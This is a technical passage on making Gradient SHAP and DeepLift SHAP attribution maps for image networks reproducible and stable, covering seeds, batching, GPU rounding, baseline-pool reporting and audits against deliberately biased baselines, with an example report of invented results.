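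Ten maps are a compromise between precision and computing time. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimated standard deviation is off by about 35% with five maps, 24% with ten and 16% with 20. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability measure for SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although five runs distorted the results somewhat on one dataset. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) used 20 runs for each case when it tested Kernel SHAP, another SHAP estimator. Both papers used tabular data, where each run usually takes much less time than a map from a large image network.

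Checking after every new map and stopping at the first good result makes it more likely that the result is good only by chance. It is safer to use the first ten maps to decide how many are needed in total, and then complete them all.

Repeated runs also can't reveal an effect that none of them sampled. If one baseline in 1,000 makes a large difference to some pixel, ten random pools of 20 will all miss it 82% of the time, and the ten maps will agree with each other. With ten pools of 1,000 and 200 draws per map, Gradient SHAP would miss it in all ten maps about 16% of the time, because 200 draws with replacement reach only about 181 different baselines in each pool. DeepLift SHAP would almost certainly include it, but it would have to run all 10,000 baselines.

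## Reproducing a map: seeds, software and reporting

Making ten maps with ten different seeds shows how much a map varies. Fixing one seed hides this variation because it gives the same map every time. A map is repeatable if the same seed, software and settings produce it again, and stable if different seeds or a different baseline pool produce nearly the same map. A map can easily be repeatable without being stable. In the toy network, with Captum's default of five draws, about 24% of seeds give x₁ a score of zero, although its expected score is 0.5. Fixing one of those seeds gives zero on every rerun.

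A seed set at the top of a script may affect the network's training as well as the random draws used to compute the map. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between rerunning an explanation method on a fixed model and retraining the model, both of which can change the explanation. Testing a map's stability therefore means keeping the trained weights fixed and changing only the draws and the baseline pool.

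### Seeding Gradient SHAP

Captum's GradientShap has no seed argument, so the user has to set seeds before calling it. Its random numbers come from several places:

- NumPy supplies the path positions, through `np.random.uniform`.
- PyTorch supplies the noise, through `torch.normal`.
- A helper function in another file picks the baselines.

Calling `np.random.seed` makes the path positions reproducible, because `np.random.uniform` draws them from NumPy's global generator. Creating a separate generator with `np.random.default_rng`, as NumPy now recommends for new code, has no effect on them. Calling `torch.manual_seed` makes the noise reproducible. To find out whether PyTorch picks the baselines, a user can turn the noise off, keep NumPy's seed and change PyTorch's. If the map stays the same, PyTorch doesn't pick them. It is simpler to seed NumPy, PyTorch and Python's `random` module immediately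 before every call, so that no other code draws random numbers in between.

A comment in the code of Captum's NoiseTunnel says that it is "very difficult to make torch.normal deterministic", but gives no details. The warning seems too strong, since `torch.manual_seed` normally makes the function's output repeatable on the same device with the same version of PyTorch. Moving from a CPU to a GPU does change the noise, because Captum draws it on whichever device holds the image, and PyTorch's CPU and GPU generators produce different numbers from the same seed. NumPy draws the path positions on the CPU in both cases.

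shap's GradientExplainer is easier to seed. According to SHAP's documentation, its `rseed` argument covers the choice of baselines, the path positions and the smoothing noise. The default is `None`, so anyone who wants a repeatable map should pass an integer.

### How the batch affects a map

GradientShap draws the path positions for a whole batch of images at once. With five draws per image, the first image gets the first five positions and the second image gets the next five. An image's map therefore depends on its place in the batch, even with the same seed.

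This example uses the toy network with A as the only baseline and assumes that picking from a pool of one uses up no random numbers. The expected scores for the image (2, 2) are (1, 1). After `np.random.seed(0)`, NumPy's first five uniform numbers are 0.55, 0.72, 0.60, 0.54 and 0.42. Four of them are above 0.5, so the image gets scores of (1.6, 1.6) if the user explains it alone. The next five are 0.65, 0.44, 0.89, 0.96 and 0.38. Three of these are above 0.5, so the same image would get scores of (1.2, 1.2) as the second in a batch.

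Even the first image's map may change with the batch size. Captum picks all the baselines before it draws any path positions, so if it uses NumPy for the baselines as well as the positions, a larger batch uses more of NumPy's random numbers before Captum draws the first position.

These differences are ordinary sampling error and shrink as the number of draws grows, but they prevent an exact rerun. Recreating a single map from a batch of 64 images requires running the whole batch again in the same order. Explaining each image in a separate call, with its own recorded seed, avoids this.

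If every image uses seed 0, all the images get the same baselines and path positions, so their errors are correlated and cancel less well in an average over the images. Using each image's number in the dataset as its seed is better for such averages. For comparing two classes or two networks on the same image, it is better to use the same baselines and path positions for both maps, because part of the sampling error is then common to both and cancels in the difference. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, written for a DeepLIFT library for genetic sequences, similarly advises using the same baselines when comparing a model's outputs.

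A memory setting can also change a map. NoiseTunnel can process the noisy copies of an image in smaller groups, but it picks the baselines once and reuses them for every full group. With 200 copies in groups of five, the map depends on at most five baselines instead of up to 200. GradientShap doesn't use this setting, but the problem could affect DeepLift when it is wrapped in NoiseTunnel with random baselines.

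### Differences that seeds don't control

Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect a sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel threads, and some operations don't combine the parts in the same order every time. According to tangermeme's tutorial, some GPU routines, such as those for max-pooling, are not deterministic even if the user sets PyTorch to use deterministic algorithms.

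The tutorial's convergence deltas show roughly how large rounding errors are. For one sequence and 20 baselines, the largest delta is about 0.000001 on a CPU and 0.0005 on a GPU. The tutorial does not explain the difference, but one likely cause is TF32, a lower-precision number format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on recent NVIDIA GPUs.

Errors this small rarely change how a map looks. Occasionally, though, a rounding error can push a ReLU's input across zero, where its gradient jumps between 0 and 1, and the gradient then magnifies the error. It therefore makes more sense to check that a rerun agrees within a small tolerance than that every digit matches.

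Other differences can be much larger:

- **Library version.** For a model with one input and several outputs, shap used to return a list with one entry per class, so `shap_values[0]` held the first class's maps for all the images. Since version 0.45.0 it has returned an array, and the same code selects the first image's maps for all the classes. An old script may run without an error and show the wrong map.
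- **Preprocessing.** Two image libraries can resize the same photo to slightly different pixel values. The baselines need the same treatment as the image.
- **Model mode.** Gradient SHAP needs evaluation mode as much as DeepLift SHAP does. In training mode, batch normalisation also updates its stored averages, so making a map changes the network.
- **Output.** Captum explains whatever number the network returns, which may be a class score or a probability. If the probability is already 0.999 halfway along the path, its gradient is close to zero from there on, although the score may still be rising. The two maps then differ in shape as well as scale.

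### Saving the baseline pool

DeepLift SHAP needs no seed once the baseline pool is fixed, because it averages over every input-baseline pair, as Captum's *Algorithms Comparison Matrix* notes. In tangermeme's example, the scores printed on a CPU are identical whether the library processes one pair at a time or 20.

The pool itself has to be recorded, because a phrase such as "100 random training images" doesn't identify it. A training set of 50,000 images contains about 10³¹² different pools of 100.

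Reporting the seed used to select the baseline images helps, but the same seed can select different images if the files are in another order or duplicates have been removed. Many training pipelines also crop and flip images at random, so the same files can produce different baselines. Saving the final array after all preprocessing is safest. For 100 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes about 60 megabytes in 32-bit precision. If the baselines are patients' scans that cannot be published, the report can list their identifiers and give a checksum, a short code computed from the array's contents. Anyone with access to the scans can use it to confirm that they have rebuilt the same baselines.

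### What one recent study reports

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, by Mateusz Cedro and Marcin Chlebus, shows how much a paper can leave open. They compared 11 networks on two datasets of chest X-rays and one of pets. For each network, they made maps with Gradient SHAP and four other methods and measured how well the maps matched masks of the relevant region. The paper's text gives these details for Gradient SHAP:

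| Setting | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 by 224 pixels, greyscale, normalised with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 | Resizing method |
| Baselines | "Stochastic" | Type and number |
| Draws | Random points on the path | Number |
| Noise | Gaussian, added to the input | Standard deviation |
| Output | "Model output" | Score or probability |
| Seeds | Three | Their values |
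| Software | Captum, for another of the methods | Versions |

The paper's text doesn't say how many draws a map used, or whether the baselines were noise or training images. The linked code may give these details. The type of baseline alone can change a map, as *BEE Metric-Adapted Explanations via Baseline Exploration-Exploitation* (2025) also points out. The skin-lesion study that used GradientExplainer does report the number of baselines in its pool and how they were spread over the classes.

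The gaps probably matter little for the main result. One of the study's two measures is the share of top-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contains. On this measure, Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients differed by at most 0.004 in all 33 combinations of network and dataset. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline has no sampling error, so too few draws can't explain much of Gradient SHAP's low accuracy. Gradient SHAP scored lower in 25 combinations, higher in four and the same in four, which is consistent with a small amount of sampling noise.

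The number of draws matters more for the study's test of whether maps depend on a network's trained weights. Cedro and Chlebus reset ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change in the map as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Gradient SHAP's maps changed more than those of integrated gradients on all eight networks, for example by 0.773 compared with 0.688 on ResNet-18. Perhaps Gradient SHAP depends more on the trained weights, but sampling error would also lower the correlation if the old and new maps used different random draws. If two maps of the unchanged network, made with different seeds, had a correlation of 0.8, the test would show a change of 0.2 between them. Measuring that correlation first would be a good control.

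Comparing the three seeds doesn't show how stable individual maps are. For each seed, Cedro and Chlebus retrained the networks and sampled 200 test images, so differences between seeds combine the effects of new weights, new images and new random draws. They attribute the small standard deviations partly to averaging over many images, so single maps could still vary a great deal.

This study suggests that a paper can describe its training in detail, including the learning rate and stopping rule, and still leave out most of what someone needs to reproduce an attribution map. One study isn't enough to show how common these omissions are.

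### Choosing baselines to hide a feature

Even a complete report can mislead if someone has picked the baselines to get a particular result. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) studied this using an imaginary audit in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*. A company's model gives different results for two groups of people, and an auditor wants to know whether the model directly uses a sensitive feature such as gender. The company's data are private, so it supplies only a sample of people as baselines.

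In 46 attacks on models of tabular data, selected samples reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on two others, without any change to the model. The auditor's statistical tests compared the model's outputs on the sample with its outputs on all the data, but consistently failed to detect the selection. Rerunning SHAP on the supplied sample would have reproduced the misleading scores.

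The toy network shows why a check on outputs can fail. Its output is zero for both A and B, so a pool of five As and 15 Bs has the same outputs as a balanced pool of 20, and the scores have the same total. But DeepLift SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.167 instead of 0.333. Looking at the baselines would raise suspicion, since a random pool of 20 contains five or fewer As only about 2% of the time. It is much harder to judge whether a set of photographs is typical, but comparing its shares of each class, hospital or camera with those in the full dataset is a start.

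Laberge and colleagues measured average attributions for groups rather than maps of single images, so their percentages don't carry over to image networks. Gradient SHAP and DeepLift SHAP probably share the weakness on images, because they also average over a pool of baselines that someone has to choose. Laberge and colleagues advise auditors to treat such explanations with scepticism even when extra evidence accompanies them.

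A stronger safeguard is to let the auditor choose the baselines. If the company can't hand over all its data, it could first give the auditor a numbered list with a checksum for every image. The auditor would then pick numbers at random and use the checksums to check whether the company had supplied the right images.

Choosing among seeds is a cruder way to get a preferred map. With five draws on the toy network, someone who tries ten seeds has a 93% chance of finding at least one seed that gives x₁ a score of zero, and can then truthfully report it. Choosing the seeds in advance prevents this. Using 200 draws also makes a score of zero practically impossible to find.

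### An example report

Suppose a researcher wants to explain why a network gives a photo a higher "fireboat" score than it gives photos of other boats. A report on the Gradient SHAP map could contain the following entries, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Score for "fireboat" before the softmax |
| Network | ResNet50 in evaluation mode, with a checksum of the weights file |
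| Image | 224 by 224 pixels, values from 0 to 1, normalised inside the network, saved as an array |
| Baselines | Ten random pools of 1,000 photos of other boats, saved as arrays |
| Draws | 200 per map, in four calls of 50 |
| Noise | None |
| Seeds | 0 to 9, one per map, set in NumPy, PyTorch and Python before the first of the four calls |
| Software and hardware | Exact versions of Python, NumPy, PyTorch, Captum and CUDA, and the GPU model |
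| Output difference | 12.0 − 8.0 = 4.0, while the scores add up to 4.1 |
| Region totals | Water jets 2.7 ± 0.1, hull 0.4 ± 0.2, everything else 1.0 ± 0.2 |
| Rank agreement | 0.40 between single maps |

The researcher would publish the average of the ten maps next to a map of standard errors, calculated from the spread of each pixel's ten scores. The ± values in the table are the standard errors of the region totals.

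The rank agreement is the average Spearman correlation over the 45 possible pairs of maps. It compares the order of the pixels' scores in two maps, and is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A value of 0.40 looks poor, but it describes single maps and the researcher is publishing an average of ten. If two single maps have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, the expected correlation between two averages of k maps each is

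$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.4 and k = 10, this is about 0.87. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for rank correlations.

A high agreement score can still hide disagreement about a particular comparison. Laberge and colleagues (2021) give an example in which five small networks all rank the same two features highest, but one network reverses their order. The agreement score for both features is still 0.87 out of 1, and that network is the second most accurate of the five. To avoid this, they report only the comparisons on which all the good models agree.

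This rule is stricter than necessary for repeated maps of one network, because a map that differs from the others usually reflects sampling error and not a different but equally valid model. It is still an easy way to decide which comparisons to report. If the water jets have a higher total than the hull in all ten maps, the researcher can say so with some confidence. It is less certain that the hull's total is really positive, because 0.4 is only two standard errors above zero, and the usual 95% threshold with ten maps is about 2.3 standard errors.
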